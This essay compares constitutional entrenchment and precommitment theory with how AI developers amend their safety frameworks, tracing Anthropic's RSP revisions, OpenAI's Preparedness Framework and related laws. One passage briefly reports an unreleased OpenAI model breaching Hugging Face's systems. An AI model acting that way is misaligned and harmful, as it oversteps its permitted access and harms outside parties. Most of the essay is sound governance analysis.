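# Constitutional entrenchment and amendment difficulty as models for binding corporate AI safety commitments

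## How AI developers' safety policies are changed today, and what entrenchment means

Constitutional entrenchment means making some legal rules harder to change than others. A parliament can usually repeal a tax law by a bare majority, but to change the constitution it may need a two-thirds majority, a second vote after an election, or the consent of regional governments. These requirements are meant to stop a temporary majority from repealing rules that an earlier majority thought worth protecting. They also protect rules that have turned out badly, which is why people have argued for two centuries about how strict they should be.

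Since 2023, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have published policies that promise precautions against catastrophes, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. The companies wrote these promises themselves and for the most part can rewrite them, and some have loosened them. Constitutions contain devices for holding authors to their own text, and the question is whether any of these could hold a company to a safety commitment once it becomes expensive.

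### What a safety framework promises

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic issued the first, called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Eleven other companies had published their own by early 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is called the Frontier Safety Framework.

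The core of such a policy is a conditional promise that if a model can do X, the developer will do Y. Under Anthropic's early policy, for example, if a model's knowledge of biology could help someone create dangerous weapons, the company would add stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL), and in May 2025 it activated the third level, ASL-3, for the relevant models. ASL-3 includes classifiers, which are programs that screen what users send and what the model sends back. In February 2026, Anthropic credited the promise with pushing it to build better classifiers (Anthropic, 2026). This is the company's assessment of its own policy, though some competitors have since built similar classifiers.

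A developer can escape a conditional promise by breaking it or by changing it, and changing it is less visible. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy called for evaluations every three months, and the company disclosed in its running log of the policy that it had finished one round three days late (Anthropic, 2026). The next version extended the interval to six months. Anthropic argued that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests, and it may well have been right. Still, the same conduct that breached the old version would comply with the new one.

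### Amendment rules and entrenchment

An amendment rule sets out who must agree to change a text, by what majority, and after what delay. In the United States, Congress can repeal an ordinary federal statute by a simple majority in each chamber plus the president's signature (leaving aside vetoes and the Senate's rules on ending debate). Amending the Constitution by the usual route under Article V requires two thirds of both chambers to propose the change and three quarters of the states, currently 38 of 50, to ratify it.

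The Sixth Amendment guarantees the right to a jury in criminal trials, so any thirteen states can preserve that right by refusing to ratify its repeal. If the right were only in a statute, a narrow majority in Congress and a willing president could end it within a week.

Entrenchment is the difference between those two procedures. A rule is entrenched only relative to an ordinary rule of the same body, so whether a company's safety framework is entrenched depends on which of the company's other rules it is compared with. Managers write and change most internal policies without anyone else's approval. A safety framework that only the board of directors can change is a little entrenched compared with those policies, because the chief executive cannot drop it alone. But it is not entrenched compared with the board's other decisions if the board can change it by the same vote it uses to approve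 a budget.

In political science, a veto player is a person or body whose agreement is necessary for a change. A body that the decision-maker only has to consult is not a veto player. Its objections may persuade or embarrass the decision-maker, but the change can go through without its agreement.

It also matters whether a change loosens a policy, allowing something the old text forbade, or tightens it, forbidding something the old text allowed. Neither Article V nor any amendment procedure that the large AI developers are known to use distinguishes between the two. Entrenching a policy is also different from enforcing it. A company could adopt a policy that nobody may amend and then ignore it, and the difficulty of amending it would make no difference unless someone outside the company had standing to complain.

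### Who can change the three main frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, has the most explicit procedure for changes. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, propose a change. The board approves it "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its board. Anthropic used nearly the same words in October 2024, as quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on that year's version.

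Under the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI handles amendments like any other safety decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Google DeepMind appears to have published no amendment procedure as such, though it committed in 2024 to publishing substantive revisions as appropriate. The rows for these two companies are less certain than Anthropic's because they are based on editions from 2025 or earlier.

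| Developer and text | Who approves a change | Who is heard but has no veto | Required delay | Duty to publish, in the company's own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP 3.4 (July 2026) | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | New text on or before the day it takes effect, with the differences in a changelog |
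| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Company leadership; the board can reverse the decision | Safety Advisory Group | None | No rule specific to amendments |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | No named body | No named body | None | Substantive revisions, as the company sees fit |

None of the procedures in the table resembles Article V of the US Constitution. No company needs a supermajority (a required share of votes above one half), a second vote, or the consent of anyone outside its own structure to change its safety policy.

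Anthropic's RSP gives the trust vetoes over some decisions, but not over amendments to the RSP. The trust must approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers, and both the board and the trust must approve a risk assessment that relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway. The amendment clause does not specially protect these vetoes or itself, so as worded, the board could delete the trust's approval powers after only consulting the trust. Whether the trustees could stop that by replacing directors depends on how secure their own powers are, which is a separate matter from the RSP.

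OpenAI's entry may soon be out of date. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The announcement followed a breach of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, by an unreleased OpenAI model. It also followed early evidence, cited in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that another model, Astra, might have reached the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattack capability.

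The old Preparedness Framework stayed in use meanwhile. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as Critical under it. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new safeguards and safety cases, and said that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review OpenAI's determinations, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. No published replacement for the framework had come to light by then.

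So for at least three months, OpenAI's practice was stricter than its written policy. It paused some training, and the new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. An amendment rule does nothing to prevent a company from exceeding its written policy, and nobody would want it to. But until the company writes the stricter practice down, it can also relax that practice at its own discretion.

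The people who apply a framework can also change while its text stays the same. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and spread the work on biological and cyber risks over other teams, according to a Financial Times story summarised in the Russian-language *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026). The company still called the Preparedness Framework the basis of its approach. An amendment rule that covered only the document would not have applied to the reorganisation.

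### How Anthropic rewrote its pause

Anthropic is the best-documented case of a developer loosening its own safety framework, partly because it keeps a better public record of its changes than most companies do.

The 2023 RSP implied that Anthropic would pause training if capabilities outran safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The 2023 policy also required board approval for any change, after consultation with the trust. A reader could reasonably have taken this for a promise that would be hard to change. Williams and Freund write that many people did, and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

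When Anthropic made the promise in 2023, it reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless bad actor seemed about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. Version 2.0, of October 2024, made this exception much broader. It allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would press the US government to act in that case.

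The exit condition had required something close to doomsday, but the new version required only a careless competitor. Anthropic published the new text, as its rule required, but it put this change, one of the most important loosenings in the policy's history, in a footnote and left it out of the changelog's list of what it considered the most notable changes.

Anthropic then made smaller changes in 2025. In version 2.1, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In version 2.2, issued the same month it activated ASL-3, it excluded more company insiders from the attackers ASL-3 security had to protect against. Anthropic explained that the relevant threats did not depend much on insiders stealing weights. This is plausible, but a company will also find this kind of explanation easiest to accept just as a requirement starts to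 constrain it.

Then came Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite. It took effect on 24 February 2026, the day on which Anthropic announced it, so that outsiders had no interval in which to object. The following commitments went:

- The language of not training or deploying without adequate safeguards, and with it the implied pause.
- The ladder of ever stricter ASLs for future models. Anthropic had never properly defined the upper rungs.
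- The unilateral promise of stronger security later on. A standard known as RAND Security Level 4, meant to keep state-level attackers from stealing weights, became a recommendation for the whole industry.
- The lower of two thresholds for AI that does AI research. Once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had owed an "affirmative case" that it had brought the risks down to an acceptable level.

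That last removal came two weeks after Anthropic concluded, on 10 February, that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the research threshold, though it conceded that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Anthropic still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, so it did a good part of the work that the threshold would have required shortly before it dropped its commitment to do that work.

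Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3 whatever other developers did. It also added obligations of a new kind. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report in which it assesses the overall danger from its models, including some used only internally, and explains why it went ahead with them. It also maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it expressly declines to call hard commitments.

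Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted it heavily. "Highly capable" means that AI could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at competitive cost, or has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

Anthropic still commits to pausing, but under narrower conditions that depend on competitors. If it has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are as good. If rivals are close behind and careless, Anthropic doesn't promise to delay, though it remains free to pause. This last case is the one that originally worried the company, and the policy's introduction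 describes it as not yet real but likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, which could leave the world less safe. The February post adds several more reasons. The thresholds had proved vague. Claude models did well enough on quick biology tests that Anthropic could not confidently claim the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and better models were out before the studies ended. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the upper-level safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND had judged Level 5, the highest of its own security standards, "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the upper levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but preferred to change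 the policy openly.

Williams and Freund also report the argument that if crossing a threshold triggers ruinous costs, the company has a motive never to announce that it has crossed it. If the developer controls both the text and the measurement, entrenching the text may only shift the evasion to the measurement. Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's rewrite at first but came to prefer it to a promise the company would not have kept, though they expect it to make the deployment of models with unacceptable risk more likely. People still disagree about whether the company had learned something or lost its nerve, but the amendment rule did not require it to persuade anyone outside its own board.

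Four revisions followed in less than five months, tightening the policy in some places and loosening it in others. Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that Anthropic may pause even where the policy does not require it. Version 3.2, later that month, tightened the policy by giving the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4, in July, required Anthropic to disclose where it has redacted a public Risk Report. It also reduced the guaranteed readership of the fully unredacted version from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic said some of the material had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

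Two of the four revisions changed the threshold for automated research, and both made it harder to reach. Version 3.1 clarified that AI must double the rate of progress in AI capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity, a lower bar, would not count. Version 3.4 excluded cases where AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much. A suspicious reader would conclude that the company was raising the threshold as it got closer to reaching it.

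Later events count against that reading. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The wording in force allowed this, since it covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. The documentation for its newest released model, dated the day before the filing, put that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty.

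At about the same time, Anthropic was considering a further update to the RSP, meant to preserve human control over the development of new models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The stated aim suggests that the update would tighten the policy. But the same amendment rule applies to tightening and loosening, and the board could rewrite the consequences of crossing the threshold around the time the company announced that it had crossed it.

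The Roadmap, a lower-level document, has an even lighter procedure for changes. Its text does not reserve them to the board, and Anthropic undertakes only to "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious merely because it cannot meet it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives goals that the company has completed or meaningfully modified. One archived goal, an internal method for finding ways around Anthropic's own safeguards, was due in January 2027 and recorded as complete in October 2026. An archive like this at least lets outsiders see afterward if the company has weakened a goal without announcing it.

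### What the law requires when a framework changes

Since 2025, legislators have begun to regulate these safety policies. Their rules impose several kinds of duty that are easy to confuse: to have a framework, to follow it, to publish changes to it, and to refrain from certain changes.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. They must review it at least once a year and, if they materially modify it, publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to a million dollars per violation. The duty to comply is a substantial addition because it lets a public authority enforce what was a voluntary promise. But the developer still decides how long that promise lasts, since nothing in the statute stops a company from loosening its framework,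 acting on the looser version the next day and explaining the change three weeks later. Anthropic's own rule is stricter on timing, as it requires publication by the day a change takes effect, but the state also requires a justification.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026). The legislature revised the act to follow California's model closely, so a developer that changes its framework should have to publish and explain the change, much as in California.

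Developers may sign the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories must reassess their safety frameworks at least every twelve months, and sooner if they have reason to think the frameworks are inadequate. Each update comes with a changelog that describes how and why the text changed, and signatories must send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The public may get only a summary.

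The Code comes closest to limiting the content of frameworks, since signatories undertake to keep theirs at the state of the art. The AI Act separately requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A developer that loosened its framework too far could therefore break the law even if it documented every change properly. This minimum standard differs from entrenchment because a developer that stays above it may loosen its framework as easily as tighten it. Regulators will have to work out exactly where the minimum lies.

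These duties may apply to a different document from the one people debate. Anthropic meets its statutory obligations through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and notes in the RSP that it handles legal definitions such as California's in documents of that kind. Under that arrangement, rewriting the RSP would trigger California's 30-day duty only if the compliance document also changed. OpenAI also has a second document alongside its Preparedness Framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, which covers manipulation and loss of control as well as cyber and weapons risks. A developer can therefore present an ambitious framework to the public while the law enforces only a more modest one written for the regulator.

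In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive has since called for further legislation that would require testing and auditing, place evaluators inside the companies, and set speed limits on AI systems that improve AI systems (Amodei, 2026). He describes the steps Anthropic has already taken in that direction as voluntary ones "which we hope to formalize over time".

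## Precommitment theory and its critics

A company that formalises its voluntary promises gives up some of its freedom to change them. Philosophers and economists call this precommitment, which means removing or penalising one's own future options to keep to a present plan. It is a common justification for entrenchment, and most writers on it start from the episode in the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can't go to the Sirens.

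### The ropes, the wax and the crew

The goddess Circe warns Ulysses that his ship will pass the Sirens. He wants to hear their song, but he knows it would make him swim to their island and die there. So he tells his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any order to untie him until they have passed the island, and he stops their ears with wax.

The mechanism has three parts, and it fails without any one of them. Ulysses has to foresee that his preference will change, since otherwise he has no reason to ask for ropes. He also has to act beforehand, because once the song starts he will no longer want to. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the theorist Jon Elster required that binding oneself start some causal process in the outside world, so a private decision to be firm tomorrow doesn't count. Finally, the crew, who would usually follow their captain's latest order, must refuse when he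 tells them to untie him.

Ulysses's shipmates serve him by refusing his order to untie him, odd as that seems. Elster opens a chapter of *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) with Spinoza's explanation that kings tell their judges to disregard any royal command that breaks established law, so the judges obey the king by refusing him. That works only if the judges can tell which command has priority. In an essay also titled *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) describes asking his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust.

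Ulysses and his crew have several advantages when he has himself tied to the mast. Circe has accurately described the danger of the Sirens, his first order tells the crew to ignore any later order to release him, and nobody thinks drowning is a reasonable choice. The crew can also see when they have passed the island. A corporate AI safety commitment is unlikely to have all of these advantages, and most objections to precommitment start from the absence of one of them.

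### Elster's change of mind

Elster (1979) wrote about people who are weak and know it. They cannot do the rational thing directly, so they arrange matters in advance to get the same result. Verbeek (2007) restates Elster's definition in terms of sets. The agent's later options must be a proper subset of those she would otherwise have had, so she loses at least one and gains none. Binding herself must also be easier than resisting temptation later. For example, a smoker who can't refuse a cigarette at midnight may still manage not to buy a packet at noon. Anthropic's 2023 promise meets the second condition, since the company made it well before any of its models needed the stricter safeguards. It does badly on the first because the board kept the option of rewriting it.

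Elster's later book allows for weaker forms of precommitment. Its opening chapter, *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), lists devices that penalize or delay an option, as well as devices that remove it or keep the agent from knowing about it. A published safety framework is the penalizing kind, because the developer can still loosen it but would suffer embarrassment and lost trust.

The same chapter gives three reasons for binding oneself. The first is passion, such as anger or fear, which usually passes. The second is a change of preference, which may not pass and need not involve any loss of reason. For example, a young idealist might give away an inheritance now because he expects to grow selfish. The third is time inconsistency, in which the plan that is best when announced is no longer best when the time comes to act. This can happen within one person who overvalues immediate rewards, or between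 people, when someone would gain by making a threat or promise that he will later prefer not to carry out.

Elster first thought that societies, like individuals, could bind themselves, and in 1979 he suggested that periodic elections might be the electorate's way of protecting itself against its own impulsiveness. He later called this a mistake. Elster (2000, *Preface and Acknowledgments*) credits his change of view to his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had remarked that people in politics never want to tie their own hands, only other people's. Elster thought this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitution-making is mainly self-binding. He pointed out that Ulysses constrained his rowers as well as himself, by putting wax in their ears.

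He argues that even a divided person has some part that can plan for the whole. Society, he wrote, has "neither an ego nor an id", and a majority at a constitutional convention has no better claim to be the real society than the minority it outvoted or a later majority. Binding others isn't necessarily wrong, since most criminal law does it. But the binders can't defend a rule by saying that the people under it chose it for themselves. They have to show that the rule is good, or that they had the authority to impose it.

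### Commitment as a bargaining move

Ulysses has himself tied up to defeat his own later wishes, but a negotiator may also bind himself to defeat someone else's. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the standard account of this second use, based on the paradox that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself.

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. If the buyer just says he won't go above $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. Any higher price now costs him more than $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. If the seller would rather sell at $16,000 than not at all, he has to accept that price.

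Schelling then points out that the seller can defeat the bet by offering the third party a small sum to release the buyer. The third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so he does better by accepting. A contract therefore binds only to the extent that the person who can waive it refuses to do so. Schelling suggests choosing someone who is hard to reach, or an institution whose business depends on never renegotiating. A buyer can also act as the agent of a board of directors that has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months.

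Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, distinguishes strategic from non-strategic precommitment, and a safety promise could be either. A developer might promise to pause because it distrusts its future judgement, or because it wants rivals to make the same promise and governments to take the danger seriously. The strategic version works only if those rivals and governments can see the commitment and believe it will last. By Schelling's reasoning, a pause should have little influence on rivals if the board that promised it can cancel it at its next meeting.

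The tactic can also serve goals other than safety. A company could bind itself to match every rival's release, perhaps by promising investors that it will. Schelling warned that two parties who commit themselves to incompatible positions may both end up stuck.

### Enabling constraints and honest disagreement

In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), the legal theorist Stephen Holmes defends constitutions on different grounds. One question he takes up is how government by consent can be squared with a constitutional convention that pre-empts later consent. He answers that some constraints create the ability to decide. A crowd cannot choose anything until it has settled how to count its choices, and cannot govern itself if the losers may reopen that question after every vote. Holmes compares such rules to grammar, which restricts what people can say but also makes it possible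 for them to say anything.

Similarly, if everyone in a company knows who tests a model and who decides whether to release it, they can argue about whether the model is dangerous instead of about whose opinion counts.

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron replied that Holmes's case is not precommitment in the proper sense. He calls it "procedural pre-decision", because a community that adopts a voting rule isn't trying to exclude any particular outcome, whereas Ulysses is. *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (Kis 2009) sets out the exchange in detail. By Waldron's standard, the amendment clause in Anthropic's safety policy is a pre-decision, while a rule against training a model without adequate safeguards would be a precommitment.

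Waldron's main objection, in *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998), concerns disagreement. Ulysses is lucid when he gives his first orders and out of his mind when he gives the later ones, so it is obvious which should stand. In politics, the people who want to change an entrenched rule are usually as sane and well-meaning as the people who wrote it, but have reached a different view about a hard question. Anyone who treats the founders' opinion as the community's true will, and the later majority's as a fit of madness, is taking a side while claiming to be neutral. Waldron adds that communities do sometimes panic, but that panics are short and a delay before the vote would deal with them without letting judges overrule a majority.

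Waldron's second objection concerns the comparison between judges and Ulysses' crew. Ulysses gave his sailors precise instructions, so they acted as an extension of his will. Judges have to use their own judgement to apply abstract principles, which makes them decision-makers in their own right. In *Law and Disagreement*, Waldron gives the example of a drinker at a party who hands a friend his car keys. If the drinker's baby falls ill and nobody else there is fit or licensed to drive, perhaps the friend should hand the keys back. A locked box would be too rigid for that, but relying on a friend who can respond to the emergency puts the friend in charge of the decision.

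Kis accepts both differences from the Ulysses story but rejects Waldron's conclusion. He argues that if disagreement and independent judgement ruled out constitutional courts, they would also rule out elected parliaments, which Waldron does not want to abolish. Parliaments often vote against what most citizens want, and their members are supposed to use their own judgement. Kis proposes that people may bind themselves to a procedure because it is more likely than the alternatives to reach correct decisions, even if nobody involved is ever irrational. The philosopher David Estlund objects to another step in Waldron's argument. People undoubtedly disagree about rights and justice, but Waldron needs the much stronger claim that any position on them could reasonably be rejected, because crazy or vicious objections do not deserve a veto.

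Kis's reply seems the better one for companies, but it depends on showing that the entrenched procedure makes fewer mistakes, which is a lot to prove. That may be easier to show for a company than for a country. Waldron asks his readers to assume that citizens argue in terms of justice and the common good, and he rejects what he calls the "predatory view of human nature". Even a reader who agrees with him can see that a developer's executives and investors usually earn more when a model is released. They may sincerely think it safe, but outsiders have a reason to want someone else to check.

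### Jefferson, Madison and rule by the dead

Even a wise precommitment may last longer than the people who made it. In a letter to James Madison dated 6 September 1789, Thomas Jefferson argued that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it and take its produce but may not burden it for the next. To estimate how long a generation lasts, he used the French naturalist Buffon's mortality tables and calculated that half of all people aged 21 or over at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time.

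Jefferson expected the reply that the living can always repeal what they dislike. He said that this was no equivalent, because repeal requires a majority to get its way through unequal representation, faction and bribery. A law that lapses by itself is easier to get rid of. (Modern sunset clauses rest on the same idea.)

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, his reply of February 1790, Madison argued that a constitution that expired on schedule would lose the respect that comes with age, encourage factions and risk a period with no government at all. If ordinary laws lapsed too, property rights would lapse with them. The obstacles that make repeal difficult would also make renewal difficult. Earlier generations leave improvements as well as debts, and people who enjoy the improvements owe something in return. Madison's most fundamental objection was that majority rule is not a law of nature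 and rests on an earlier agreement that most living people never expressly accepted. Unless silence can count as consent, nobody born after that agreement is bound by a majority vote, including a vote for repeal.

Jefferson's generations are very short in a company. If a fifth of the staff leaves each year, half of those present when the company adopted a policy will be gone in a little over three years. But Madison's reply is also stronger for a company than for a country. A director who takes a seat under an existing safety policy has accepted it fairly explicitly, whereas nobody chooses where to be born. A later board also inherits its predecessors' improvements, including any staff and customer trust that the company's promises helped it gain.

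### Who ties whom at a developer

The founders are the obvious candidates for Ulysses, since they can say at the start that they expect to face temptation. But much of what they set up will bind their successors, which is Elster's case of binding others. If Ulysses is the board, the same body makes the commitment and is later bound by it, but it keeps the power to release itself. The staff are a less natural fit because many have no power to make the promise, although they can refuse to help break it.

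When a chief executive asks for a law that would slow the whole industry, as Anthropic's has, he is asking to bind his rivals as well as himself. Seip would probably have focused on the rivals. But binding rivals is not a reason to oppose a good law, and a company that fears being undercut has an honest reason to prefer such a law to a promise that binds only itself.

The temptations that a safety commitment should guard against, the Sirens in the Ulysses analogy, are hard to identify. Revenue comes closest to pure temptation, because a model's earnings are no evidence that it is safe. Investor pressure is similar, except that investors may be able to withhold money the company needs. A rival's release is both a temptation and a source of information. It puts a cautious company at a greater competitive disadvantage, but it also shows what other companies can already do, and so whether holding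 back still protects anyone.

For the crew, a developer needs people who can refuse an order and who gain nothing by obeying it. The existing candidates are poor:

- The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, which is a decent substitute for wax. On changes to the safety policy, however, the board only has to consult them.
- OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends, and the leadership decides.
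- Employees can resign or refuse to do the work, but those who own shares can hear the song quite well.
- California's attorney general can penalise a developer for breaking its framework, but only the version in force at the time. An official in that position holds Ulysses to his most recent order, which is the opposite of what he asked the crew to do.

*Parchment and Politics*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, asks what could hold a political community to its commitments, as the ropes held Ulysses to the mast, when its most powerful members would gain by breaking them. Reputation is currently the main constraint holding AI companies to their safety commitments.

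The comparison also leaves out the people whom safety policies are supposed to protect. Ulysses had himself tied up to save his own life. If a developer's model helps someone release a pathogen, most of the victims will never have worked for the company or bought its shares. So a safety commitment doesn't need the theory of self-binding to justify it, any more than a speed limit does. The theory is still useful for working out whether the commitment will hold.

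### One loosening, two observers

Suppose that two of Anthropic's trustees had held a veto in February 2026, when the company dropped its implied promise to pause.

The first trustee thinks the company is giving in to a temptation that its commitment was meant to guard against. The 2023 policy already accounted for the danger of a reckless rival, and it allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The company's main reason now is that less careful competitors would carry on during a pause, which is close to the plea that Ulysses ordered his crew to ignore. The trustee also rejects the argument that some of the strongest safeguards look impossible for one company to achieve, because a promise not to proceed without adequate safeguards is meant for the case in which they are unavailable.

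The second trustee sees evidence that nobody had in 2023. At that time, one company's promise to stop might have led others to stop too, or governments to step in. By 2026 governments had moved slowly, and Anthropic thought it would probably face careless rivals close behind it. In that case, stopping alone would remove a relatively careful developer from the race without reducing the danger. The aim is still a safer world, but the plan for reaching it rested on a wrong forecast, and the commitment now prevents the company from changing that plan.

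Neither trustee's judgment is impaired, so Waldron's objection applies, but the company's reasons do not all support the same change. Vague thresholds are a reason to write clearer ones, and inconclusive biology tests are hardly a reason to relax. Only the argument from competition supports dropping the pause itself, and those who wrote the original commitment had foreseen that argument and mostly ruled it out. The trustees mainly disagree about whether it had become much stronger since 2023. That depends on how close the rivals were, how careless they were, and whether they would have responded to a pause. Someone with access to the evidence and no stake in the answer could have investigated this, but Anthropic's board did not need such a person's agreement. If it had, the first trustee could have blocked the change, perhaps wrongly.

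## Supermajorities and the consent of several bodies

A trustee with a veto would protect a safety commitment whether or not it was worth keeping, so the drafters of an amendment rule have to decide how much agreement to require. They can require more votes within one body or the consent of a second body, and constitutions that are hard to amend often require both.

### What a higher threshold costs

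In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock ask which voting rule a person would choose before knowing what the group will vote on. Under any rule short of unanimity, the group may make decisions that hurt him, and Buchanan and Tullock call his expected losses from these decisions external costs. External costs fall as the required number of votes rises, and they reach zero at unanimity, where he can block any decision that would hurt him. But persuasion and bargaining take time, and these decision costs rise with the number of people who must agree. They rise fastest near unanimity, because each of the last few holdouts can demand something for his vote. The best rule minimizes the sum of external and decision costs.

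On this account, a bare majority is not inherently fairer than any other threshold. The best threshold also depends on the subject. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to want near-unanimity before the group could change their basic rights, and to accept a much lower threshold for routine decisions.

Unanimity removes external costs only for people who have a vote. If an AI developer's seven directors all agree to drop a safeguard, the public still bears the risk. A higher voting threshold on the board helps outsiders only if some director is likely to object on their behalf.

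Suppose that each of the seven directors, deciding independently, has a 60% chance of backing a proposal to loosen the safety policy. The proposal has a 71% chance of passing if it needs at least four votes, 42% if it needs five, 16% if it needs six and 3% if it needs all seven. Each extra vote required makes the policy much harder to loosen, even though the directors are no more cautious.

The same threshold applies to every proposal, but directors may be more likely to support some proposals than others. The last two columns of the table assume that a director has a 30% chance of backing a reckless loosening and a 90% chance of backing a sound change.

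| Who must agree | A 60% proposal passes | A reckless loosening passes | A sound change fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 directors | 71% | 12.6% | 0.3% |
| 5 of 7 directors | 42% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| 6 of 7 directors | 16% | 0.4% | 15.0% |
| All 7 directors | 3% | 0.02% | 52.2% |
| 4 of 7 directors and 3 of 5 trustees | 48% | 2.1% | 1.1% |

The probabilities are invented, but they show the trade-off. For a board acting alone, requiring five votes works best if reckless and sound proposals are equally common and passing a reckless one does as much harm as blocking a sound one. If passing a reckless one does ten times as much harm, the board should require six. Unanimity does slightly worse than six votes even when the harm is a hundred times greater, because it blocks more than half of the sound changes. Buchanan and Tullock treated decision costs mostly as time and haggling, but the loss of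 good changes that never pass is also a decision cost, and probably a larger one for a safety policy.

In the bottom row, a change needs a simple majority in both the board and a separate five-member body. The second body backs the 60% proposal 68% of the time, so both approve it about 48% of the time (0.71 × 0.68). Adding the second body lets through fewer reckless changes and blocks fewer sound ones than raising the board's own threshold to five. A second body can therefore work better than a stricter vote among the same people, provided that it decides independently of the board.

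### When a second body adds nothing

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis explains the effect of requiring more bodies to consent. The simplest version of his theory puts every possible policy on a line. Suppose 0 is a safety policy that requires nothing, 10 is one that forbids all development, and the current policy, the status quo, is at 6.

Each veto player has an ideal point on the line and prefers policies closer to it. A board whose ideal point is 3 is three steps from the status quo at 6, so it would accept any policy between 0 and 6. If the board decides alone, it moves the policy to 3. If trustees with an ideal point of 5 must also agree, the policy has to stay between 4 and 6, because the trustees are only one step from the status quo. Tsebelis calls the set of policies that both bodies accept the winset of the status quo, and the smaller it is, the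 harder the policy is to change.

If the policy had started at 4, the winset would be empty, because the board would accept only a lower policy and the trustees only a higher one. The winset is also empty for every other policy from 3 to 5, since each body would block any change the other wanted.

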